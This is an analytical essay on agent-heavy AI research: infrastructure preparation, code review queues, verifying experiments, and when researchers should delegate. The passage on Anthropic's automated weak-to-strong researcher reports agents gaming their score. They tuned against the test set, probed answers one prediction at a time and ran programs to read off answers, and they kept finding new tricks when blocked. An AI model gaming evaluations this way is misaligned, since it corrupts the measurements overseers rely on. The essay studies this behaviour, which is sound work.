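The main reason to do little preparation is that better models may cope with disorganized infrastructure. OpenAI's experience with troubleshooting gives this some support. If agents fail mostly because they lack skill, as Khatri's close failures suggest, a lab might gain more from the next model than from another month of writing documentation. An agent may also be able to read the code and write the missing documentation itself.

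Preparation can become a hindrance. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude cannot do, which become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle. Anthropic's engineers added resets to prevent this, then had to revisit them with Claude Opus 4.5.

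*Agent Harness Engineering*, an essay on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, claims that a decent model with a great harness (the setup around the model) beats a great model with a bad harness. This claim is based on the writer's own experience and can hold only within limits. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineer reports that better prompts and harnesses raised Claude's performance well above its starting point but eventually stopped helping.

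A document that explains a confusing function may soon be useless, because a better model can work out what the function does by reading or running the code, but no model can recover a decision that nobody recorded. Better models also do not speed up a 20-minute test suite, and slow systems become a bigger problem if those models run more tests and submit more changes. Anthropic began building Scion at about the time its staff got Claude Mythos Preview, which increased the volume of code and made the new system more necessary.

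The new model also made Scion easier to build. Engineers had written a program, mostly by hand, to import code from Git. An early version of Mythos Preview rewrote it to run four times as fast with a twentieth of the memory. In five months, seven people built Scion, along with a code-review tool and about six related systems, and moved the company onto them. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* compares this with a project at Google that took more than four years and a larger team, though Google's task was harder.

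People still made the main design decisions. Anthropic's engineers said they very often had to tell Claude "no" because it would break basic constraints of the system or guard against hypothetical problems. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) adds that Claude sometimes ignored existing tools and wrote something inefficient instead. Anthropic says it uses more tokens for internal development than other companies could realistically pay for, so the five months may be hard to match elsewhere.

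Agents are less reliable at writing their own instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agent-written instruction files did not help, and that files from stronger models were no better overall than files from weaker ones. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that writes a guide from the code alone mostly repeats what the next agent could read in the code. It is more useful to have an agent turn people's review comments and bug reports into documents or automatic checks, as Lopopolo's team did, because the comments and reports contain information that was not in the code.

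Preparation that also helps people is the least likely to be wasted. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* credits the company's rapid adoption of agents partly to years of investment in internal platforms and good engineering practice, much of it made before agents existed. A lab has reason to speed up its tests and record its experiments properly whichever model comes next. It can put off writing general guides to its code, and it can remove old workarounds whenever a new model succeeds just as often without them.

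## Checking AI-written code and AI-run experiments

Good tests and records make an agent's work easier to check, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it. For code, this usually happens during review, which can become the slowest step once agents write most of the code.

### How a review queue builds up

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day. Changes arrive at random times, and some take longer to review than others. In the standard model of a single queue, the average time from submitting a change to the end of its review is

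*W* = 1 / (10 − *a*) days,

where *a* is the number of changes that arrive per day.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to get through review |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 12 | Keeps growing, as the backlog rises by 2 changes a day |

A review takes a tenth of a day on average. When 9 changes arrive each day, a change waits an average of nine-tenths of a day before its review starts. When 12 arrive each day, 40 changes are waiting after 20 working days, and the backlog keeps growing until the team submits fewer changes or reviews more of them.

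A team could go from 5 changes a day to 8 and hardly notice the delay, but slightly more output might then leave changes waiting for days. Extra review capacity helps most near the limit. If 9 changes arrive a day, raising capacity from 10 reviews a day to 11 cuts the average time from a day to half a day. But the formula does not account for differences between changes. If agents submit larger changes that take longer to read, review capacity falls just as arrivals rise.

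### Anthropic's automated reviewer

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced Anthropic's automated reviewer in March, reports that the review bottleneck at Anthropic was also affecting its customers. When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each one to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A person still has to approve the change. Since Anthropic began using the tool, the share of its pull requests that get substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

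Anthropic also tested an automated reviewer on its own past bugs. It estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had all passed Anthropic's existing checks, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the estimate doesn't cover how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

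False alarms may not be a big problem, since engineers at Anthropic marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The rate would probably be higher by Tricorder's stricter standard, which also counted ignored findings. A typical review took about 20 minutes and cost customers $15 to $25. At that price, reviewing the 30,000 changes that Anthropic merged per day in September would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day. The company probably pays much less to run its own models, but automated review still uses compute that researchers could use for experiments.

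A benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft gives a better idea of what such reviewers miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to review agents without telling them it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its top five comments. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the change was merged. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7% overall.

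The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where recognizing a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They also did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that involved distant parts of the code. They mostly read code and rarely ran it, and some were misled by the description of what a change did. A lab's training code is also private and full of dependencies between distant parts, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how agents would perform on it.

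The benchmark measures how many known bugs the agents catch, but not how much time the agents' other comments take up. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems, but did not find additional serious ones or save time.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Most of the increase came as developers accumulated months of practice with AI tools, and little of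 it came right after the announcement.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were contributing, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
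| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the additional code was approved without comment, reviewed automatically, or both.

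Waiting times fit the queue model. He and colleagues measured the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge. For pull requests that got a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share skipped the slow queue.

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the merge rate fell only a little. Half of all pull requests were already getting approval without comment, so some of the old human review may have been unnecessary. But automated review expanded while human review shrank, so the company never tested what happens when code gets less review overall. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality once reviewers approve more readily. Reverts are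 better evidence, but they don't capture bugs that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

Human review is also less common in public projects where people use AI heavily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed open-source AI repositories from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use got a review from a person other than the author. The rate was typically 8 points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors appropriately. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents, so some of them already worked with little review.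 *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from contributors with little stake in the code were approved fastest.

A lab could sensibly skip human review for a script that one researcher will run once and delete. It has more reason to review the code that prepares data for a large training run, because a mistake there may make the model slightly worse without causing a crash, and the team might blame something else instead of reverting the code.

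### Why passing tests does not make a result true

Some research results can be checked reliably. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A timer and the correctness checks are enough to confirm the speed-up, although its size depends on how much the original code could be improved.

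Most experiments are harder to check, because the code can work as written and the conclusion can still be wrong. Suppose an agent tests a new sparse-attention pattern, the code passes every test, and the model scores half a point higher than the baseline. The new version may have had a lucky random seed, the agent may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline, or some of the evaluation documents may also have been in the training data.

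Testing more ideas can make wrong conclusions more common, even if every experiment is as careful as before. Suppose an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an idea that works (its power) and a 5% chance of passing one that doesn't. If a lab tests *N* ideas, of which *g* are good, the share of apparent successes that are real is

*S* = 0.8*g* / (0.8*g* + 0.05(*N* − *g*)).

If a team tests 100 ideas and 10 are good, it gets on average 8 real successes and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of its apparent successes are real. If agents let the team test 1,000 ideas and 20 are good, it gets 16 real successes and 49 false ones, so about 25% are real.

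| Experiments | Real successes | False successes | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas, 10 good | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 1,000 ideas, 20 good | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1,000 ideas, 20 good, each success repeated once | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 1,000 ideas, 20 good, with 30% power | 6 | 49 | 11% |

The share falls because good ideas make up 2% of the larger set and 10% of the smaller one. If agents' ideas were as good on average as the researchers' own, the share would stay at 64% however many the lab tested. But people who can run only 100 experiments choose the ones they find most promising, so the next 900 ideas are probably worse. The larger search still finds twice as many good ideas, but the team now has to pick them out of 65 apparent successes instead of 12 or 13.

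### What it costs to confirm a result

Replication means running the experiment again, ideally with new random seeds and by someone else. Repeating all 65 apparent successes adds only 6.5% to the original 1,000 experiments and raises the share of successes that are real to 84%. The team also loses about three good ideas that fail the second time by bad luck. But replication mainly protects against false successes that arise by chance. If test documents leaked into the training data, a second run on the same data will produce the same false success.

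A held-out test guards against results that depend on one dataset. The team sets aside data that nobody uses to develop or choose a method, then tests the finished method on that data. This takes little compute, but the test becomes less reliable as people or agents use its scores to decide what to try next. For example, if an agent runs a useless method with 20 random seeds and keeps the best result, the chance that at least one run passes a significance test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Once the held-out data has been reused in this way, the lab needs new data, which can be slow to collect.

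Larger runs test whether an idea that helps a small model also helps a big one, and they are by far the most expensive check. If each costs 100 times as much as a small experiment, testing all 65 successes at large scale would cost as much as 6,500 small experiments, over six times the cost of the original search. Repeating the successes at small scale first would leave about 15 for the larger test and reduce the total to the cost of about 1,600 small experiments. A lab can therefore save large runs for the ideas that pass the cheaper check, but agents that produce more candidates will still increase the demand for large runs.

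### A research problem with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents do research with an automatic score to guide them. The agents had to train a strong model with guidance only from a weaker one, which stands in for the problem people face when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

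The score was the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovered. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If a method gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, posted its findings to a shared forum and sent predictions to a server that returned the score. The agents did much better when each began with a different, loosely defined direction. Without one, they quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost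 three times as much as the two researchers.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also request scores as often as they liked, which effectively let them tune against the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On coding problems, where they were supposed to predict whether a program was correct, they ran the program and read off the answer.

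None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work, which would have made the score nearly useless as a guide. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

The 97% figure came from a dataset of chat responses. Anthropic also tested the agents' two best methods on kinds of data the agents had not used to develop them. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still double the human baseline. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

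The test closest to a lab's real work was the least successful. Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, and Wen and colleagues report a gain of half a point, which was not statistically significant. The company's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had recovered 78% on the chat data, so the trial doesn't show that the best method would have failed. The researchers also suspect that they adapted the method poorly to the larger model. Still, a lab that had adopted the method because of its small-scale score would probably have gained nothing.

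People spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent devising them. Delegation saves time only if checking the work is faster than doing it, and here that depended on the problem having a single objective score. People had also chosen the problem, built the test and looked for cheating. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from producing ideas to evaluating them.

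### A research problem without a score

The Princeton-led study mentioned earlier, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on research that could not be graded automatically. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data that no longer resemble its training data.

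An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors wrote each question without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budget, and graded the finished papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

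The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, debugging the rented machines and running hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

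These experiments had too little power. By the earlier arithmetic, a lab that tests 1,000 ideas with 30% power misses 14 of the 20 good ones, and only 11% of its apparent successes are real. The missed ideas may do more lasting harm than the false successes, because a lab will rarely spend money rechecking an idea it has recorded as a failure.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. The agents had AI reviewers throughout, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to run a better experiment. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

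A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, produced similar failures. That agent did find a dataset with a real shift, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with little left for larger experiments. This makes it less likely that the first agent's software caused the poor result.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Any of this could have made them harsher. This probably did not decide the outcome, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and the problems with the data were plain. It could matter much more if a future agent's paper is nearly good enough. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor's known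 doubts could have influenced the study, which they helped to lead, and says they want people who disagree with them on the core team next time.

The study also could not use Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have appeared since. It is unclear how much of a frontier lab's progress depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on problems with a measurable score to improve. But checking the work was clearly easier in Anthropic's project, where a server could score the weak-to-strong methods on demand, than in this study, where grading an open-ended paper required experts who had spent months on the question.

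### When AI can check AI

Agents may be able to do the checking too. They already review most of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied, and they get better at it with each new model. An AI reviewer can also read every log file and repeat every experiment, which no person has time to do.

A second AI reviewer adds less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 70% of what the first missed, and only 9 errors get past both. But suppose both miss 20 of the errors because they lack the same information, such as an unwritten convention, and each independently misses 10 of the other 80. Each still misses 30, but about 21 now get past both. Adding more reviewers that lack the same information would not bring that number below 20.

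Using models from different companies can make their mistakes less related. Yang and colleagues used a majority vote among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge whether a review had identified the right bug. The three models agreed almost perfectly, but that may be because they learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. A better reason to trust their verdicts is that they also matched people's on a sample of 40 reviews.

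Giving the checker different evidence can help even more. A reviewer that reads an agent's account of an experiment may accept the agent's faulty assumption, as some review agents accepted misleading descriptions of code. If it instead ignores the account and reruns the experiment on new data, it can catch the error even if it is the same model as the agent. Anthropic did something similar when it compared Claude's suggestions with researchers' own decisions at 129 points where a project had gone off course. The model making each suggestion saw only the work up to that point, while the Claude model judging it could also see how the session ended. The judge could still have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

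The reviews in the Princeton study show how hard it is to tell whether an AI checker is any good. They consistently and rightly recommended rejection, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' own reviewer was also too lenient, mostly calling the papers weak rejects when the experts found them clearly unacceptable. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Adding a more lenient reviewer can therefore make matters worse if the agent chooses which one to believe.

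A lab could measure how often its checkers miss errors, and how often they miss the same ones, by planting errors in experiments it already trusts. It might leak some test data into training or weaken a baseline, mix the altered experiments with sound ones, and record which errors each checker misses. If two checkers each miss 30% of the planted errors and both miss the same 25%, adding the second catches only another 5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same error only about 9% of the time.

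People can plant only the kinds of errors they think of, and Wen and colleagues did not foresee how their agents would cheat. So the lab would also need experts to examine a random sample of the results its AI checkers had accepted. If they examined 100 and found nothing wrong, the lab could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of accepted results were bad. This might take a few days for code, but it could occupy a small team for months for open-ended research, where one careful review can take days. The lab would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever a new model changed the kinds of mistakes its agents make.

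## When researchers trust agents enough to delegate

A researcher can lose time by delegating even when the agent usually succeeds, because checking its work takes time. Whether she saves time depends on how long the task would take her, how long checking takes, and how often the agent fails.

### A rule for delegating

Suppose a researcher could do a task herself in *h* hours, while instructing an agent and checking its work would take her *c* hours. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails she has to do the whole task herself. If she delegates, she can expect to spend *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours. This is less than *h* when

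*c* < *ph*.

If a task would take a researcher six hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes two, delegating saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. If instructing and checking take five hours, the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time.

| Hours to instruct and check a six-hour task | Success rate needed | Expected saving if the agent succeeds 80% of the time |
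|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3.8 hours |
| 2 | 33% | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 1.8 hours |
| 4 | 67% | 0.8 hours |
| 5 | 83% | Loss of 0.2 hours |

The rule counts only the researcher's own hours, so it makes no difference if the agent works all night. It is somewhat pessimistic about failures, since she can often keep part of what the agent did. But it also assumes that she recognizes every failure. Let *e* be the extra chance, compared with doing the work herself, that a wrong result gets through, and let *D* be the cost of such an error in hours of her time. Delegation then pays only when

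*c* + *eD* < *ph*,

where *p* is now the chance that she accepts the agent's result.

In the second row of the table, delegation saves 2.8 hours. If *e* is 2% and the task is a plotting script in which an error would take five hours to fix, the expected loss from errors is six minutes. If the task is preparing data for a large training run and an error would waste the equivalent of 2,000 hours, the expected loss at the same error rate is 40 hours. Delegating this task would be worthwhile for her only if *e* were below 0.14%, or about one error in 700. More checking could reduce *e*, but another 2.8 hours of it would cancel the time saved. A lab can sometimes reduce *D* instead, for example by trying the data on a short run first.

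The researcher and the lab may also disagree about *D*. She may delegate more than the lab would want, because delegating saves her hours and the lab pays for most of a ruined run. She may delegate less if colleagues would blame her more for an agent's mistake than for her own.

### Giving up on a tool after seeing it err

Researchers have to estimate *p* and *e* from experience, and experiments with other kinds of automation suggest that people misjudge both. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts. In three, participants used MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Some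 had already seen how the model's forecasts compared with the right answers.

People forecast less accurately than the model in every study, with 15 to 29% more error in forecasts about students and 90 to 97% more in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though 83% of those who could compare the two had seen the model do better. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person make larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one.

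Participants were also more willing to choose the model over someone else's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because it draws on separate experiments, but they suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them. If so, AI researchers could be more averse to agents than their technical knowledge would suggest.

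In these studies, giving up on the model was always a mistake. But an agent may be worse than the researcher at a task and useful only because it saves her time, so a failure can be a good reason to stop delegating. Suppose an agent has succeeded in eight of ten attempts and then fails the eleventh. Her estimate of its success rate should fall from 80% to 73%. If a six-hour task takes two hours to instruct and check, she should continue, because delegating saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 33% of the time. If instructing and checking take four and a half hours, that threshold rises to 75%, and she has reason to stop. A researcher with algorithm aversion would stop in both cases and would not find out when a later model could do the work.

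Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. Researchers can edit an agent's code and redirect it during a task, so they may be more forgiving of agents than the study's participants were of a fixed statistical model.

### Ceasing to check a tool that usually works

The opposite mistake is to rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. It can lead people to miss the automation's failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people perform a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and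 low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the system caught 14 when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. People whose system alternated between high and low reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among people whose system's reliability was constant. All of them knew that the system was not completely reliable. When it stopped working altogether near the end, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the others.

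A researcher who reads one agent's results while directing several others is in a similar position, since she has her own work to do and the agents behave much the same from day to day. In the 1993 study, people who only had to watch the system caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This is some reason to set aside time for checking instead of fitting it between other tasks. But the participants watched meters for an hour or two, which is very different from reading an experiment's results.

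If people check less carefully as agents improve, more errors could go undetected. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time and its user catches 90% of the errors, leaving 2% of all results wrong and undetected. If a better agent is wrong 5% of the time but its user catches only half the errors, that share rises to 2.5%. The 1992 experiment does not show this effect, because people did about equally badly with the constant system whether it caught 9 malfunctions or 14. Its results suggest that the danger comes from steady behaviour rather than high reliability. However, Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could still limit performance when automation was at least 99% reliable.

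People give coding agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from early 2026 in which new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe, or they may have stopped checking its work. To find out which, Anthropic would need to know how many errors each group let through.

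### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. For most of the rest, they worked with Claude, directing it and checking the results.

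This figure is imprecise. Some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean light oversight. A similar question about the following year in the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, had answer options in bands of 20 percentage points. The lowest was 0 to 20%, so someone who could delegate nothing would have given the same answer as someone who could delegate 19%.

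The sample was not random either. Sixty-eight people responded to posts in company Slack channels, and 64 responded out of 207 others who were messaged directly. Responses were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply. METR later criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions. The 2025 study also predates every model that made agents central to the labs' work, since Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the best available at the time. It is useful mainly as evidence of how people decided what to delegate.

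Their reasons mostly fit the rule. They delegated work that was easy to verify, which keeps *c* small, and throwaway code, for which *D* is small. One person rarely used Claude for tasks of under ten minutes, where *h* is too small to justify writing instructions. Another complained of a "cold start problem", because explaining how the team's code worked could take longer than doing the job. Some staff spent more time on certain kinds of work when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did, so they may have misjudged *c*.

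Some reasons for delegating were unrelated to time. One engineer was less likely to use Claude on more exciting tasks, and respondents said they would not have enjoyed 44% of their Claude-assisted work. They also estimated that 27% of it would not otherwise have been done. If Claude fails at such work, nobody has to redo it, so delegating is worthwhile whenever the chance of success times the value of the result exceeds the effort of instructing and checking.

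Many people said they started with simple requests and moved on to harder ones. An engineer compared this with Google Maps, which he used at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for his daily commute. Usage records show the same pattern. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in the average session, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. But the models also improved during this period, so the change could reflect growing trust, growing ability, or both.

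### Success rates and interventions in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was succeeding in 76% of Anthropic staff's sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, after a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

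Under the delegation rule, a six-hour task is worth delegating at 26% only if instructing and checking take less than 1.6 hours. A rise to 76% raises that limit to almost 4.6 hours.

Anthropic used Claude to judge these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. If staff relied on the agent too much and checked its work less, they would correct fewer mistakes, and more sessions could appear successful even though the work was no better. The figure also covers only tasks that staff chose to give to Claude, and Claude would probably do worse on those they kept for themselves.

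According to OpenAI, humans corrected or redirected agents at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, in the six months before September 2026. OpenAI used an agent to classify the outcomes and left out uncertain ones. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how many failed.

Intervening in an agent's work can take little time. Suppose a researcher spends an hour instructing an agent and checking its work on a task that would take her six hours. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, and half of those successes need a 30-minute correction from her. On average, she spends 1 hour on instructions and checking, 9 minutes on corrections and 2.4 hours redoing failures, or about 3.5 hours. The interventions add little to the total, but she has to be available for them. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may wait until morning,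 and if she runs eight such tasks at once, she can expect two or three interruptions.

Agents' success rates also vary so much between kinds of work that a researcher can sensibly trust an agent with one job but not another. At the rates OpenAI reported in November, delegating six hours of monitoring a training run would save time if instructing the agent and checking its work took less than 4.7 hours. For six hours of writing code for serving models, the limit would be 1.5 hours.

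### Choosing the next step

Researchers have been especially reluctant to delegate decisions about direction. In the 2025 study, Anthropic's staff mostly kept high-level design and questions of taste for themselves, though many expected that boundary to move. The company's comparison of next steps, described earlier, offers some evidence on whether they were right. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, proposed a better step 51% of the time at moments when the researcher had gone off course, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

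To check whether the judge, itself a Claude model, was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases, which at least shows that it did not favour AI suggestions regardless of quality.

Together, the two results suggest that researchers were right to keep making these decisions themselves. If the researcher makes a mistake in a fraction *x* of decisions, the model's suggestion is better in 0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) of cases. This exceeds one half only if *x* is above 68%, so a model that replaced the researcher would usually do worse unless she was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Many real decisions are neither clearly strong nor clearly mistaken, and the tests didn't cover these.

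A researcher does not know in advance whether an agent's suggestion will help, but she can ask for one and decide whether to follow it. Asking takes a few minutes and would be most valuable when she is already stuck. The Indian Express reports that METR found a similar division of work at Anthropic in late 2026, with people in control and most of the acceleration coming from models used as research assistants.

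### Delay or good judgement

According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they get in practice a "deployment overhang". It points to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50 percent success rate. But at that success rate, delegating a five-hour task is worthwhile only if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than two and a half hours. Some of the unused autonomy may therefore not be worth using.

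Low trust does not necessarily stop people from using agents. Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them. A developer who checks everything can still benefit from a tool she distrusts if checking is quick.

In late 2025, most of researchers' hesitation to delegate open-ended work was probably justified, because agents failed at it about three times in four. Since then, out-of-date beliefs have become a more plausible cause of hesitation. If agents' success rate rises steadily from 26% to 76% over six months, a researcher who judges by her average experience over that period will estimate it at 51%, which was the true rate three months earlier. While the trend continues, she will start delegating each kind of task about three months after doing so becomes worthwhile. This delay is a real loss when new models arrive every few months,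 but it is far shorter than the delays in the history of electrification. Colleagues could shorten it further by sharing their results.

A lab could directly measure what it loses when researchers delegate too little. Whenever researchers were unsure whether to delegate a task, the lab could decide at random, then record the total hours spent, including rework, and any errors found later. If the delegated tasks took less time and had no more errors, the researchers had been too cautious. The lab would have to track the results for months, because the errors that matter most are those nobody notices at first.

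Familiarity with agents does less to justify delegating the most expensive runs. A researcher who has seen an agent write a hundred successful plotting scripts still knows little about whether it makes an error once in 700 data preparations. Long use of agents could even make her a worse judge of their work. Some of Anthropic's engineers feared losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, and one occasionally did a task by hand to stay in practice, knowing Claude could have done it.

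## Reorganizing research work and its management

A researcher who hands one task to an agent can wait for the result, but a researcher who hands over several at a time spends much of her day dividing up work, writing instructions and combining results.

### A day spent directing agents

In the sparse-attention project, a researcher working alone might take a week to implement one pattern, train a small model with it over the weekend and study the result on Monday. With agents, she starts by deciding which parts of the project can run separately. One agent can implement three patterns while another tunes the baseline and a third assembles a test set of long documents. She can't compare the patterns properly until the test set exists, so she has to settle the test set first.

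She then writes a specification for each agent. It has to include what a colleague would already know from attending the team's meetings, such as which model is the usual baseline and how much compute a pilot deserves. It also has to say which files the agent may change, when to give up and what evidence to bring back. Agents may soon stop following even a good specification. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* quotes the five recurring failures that Kirgis and colleagues found in their agents, which include "instruction drift" and "poor resource awareness". She therefore has to check later the same day that each agent is still doing what she asked.

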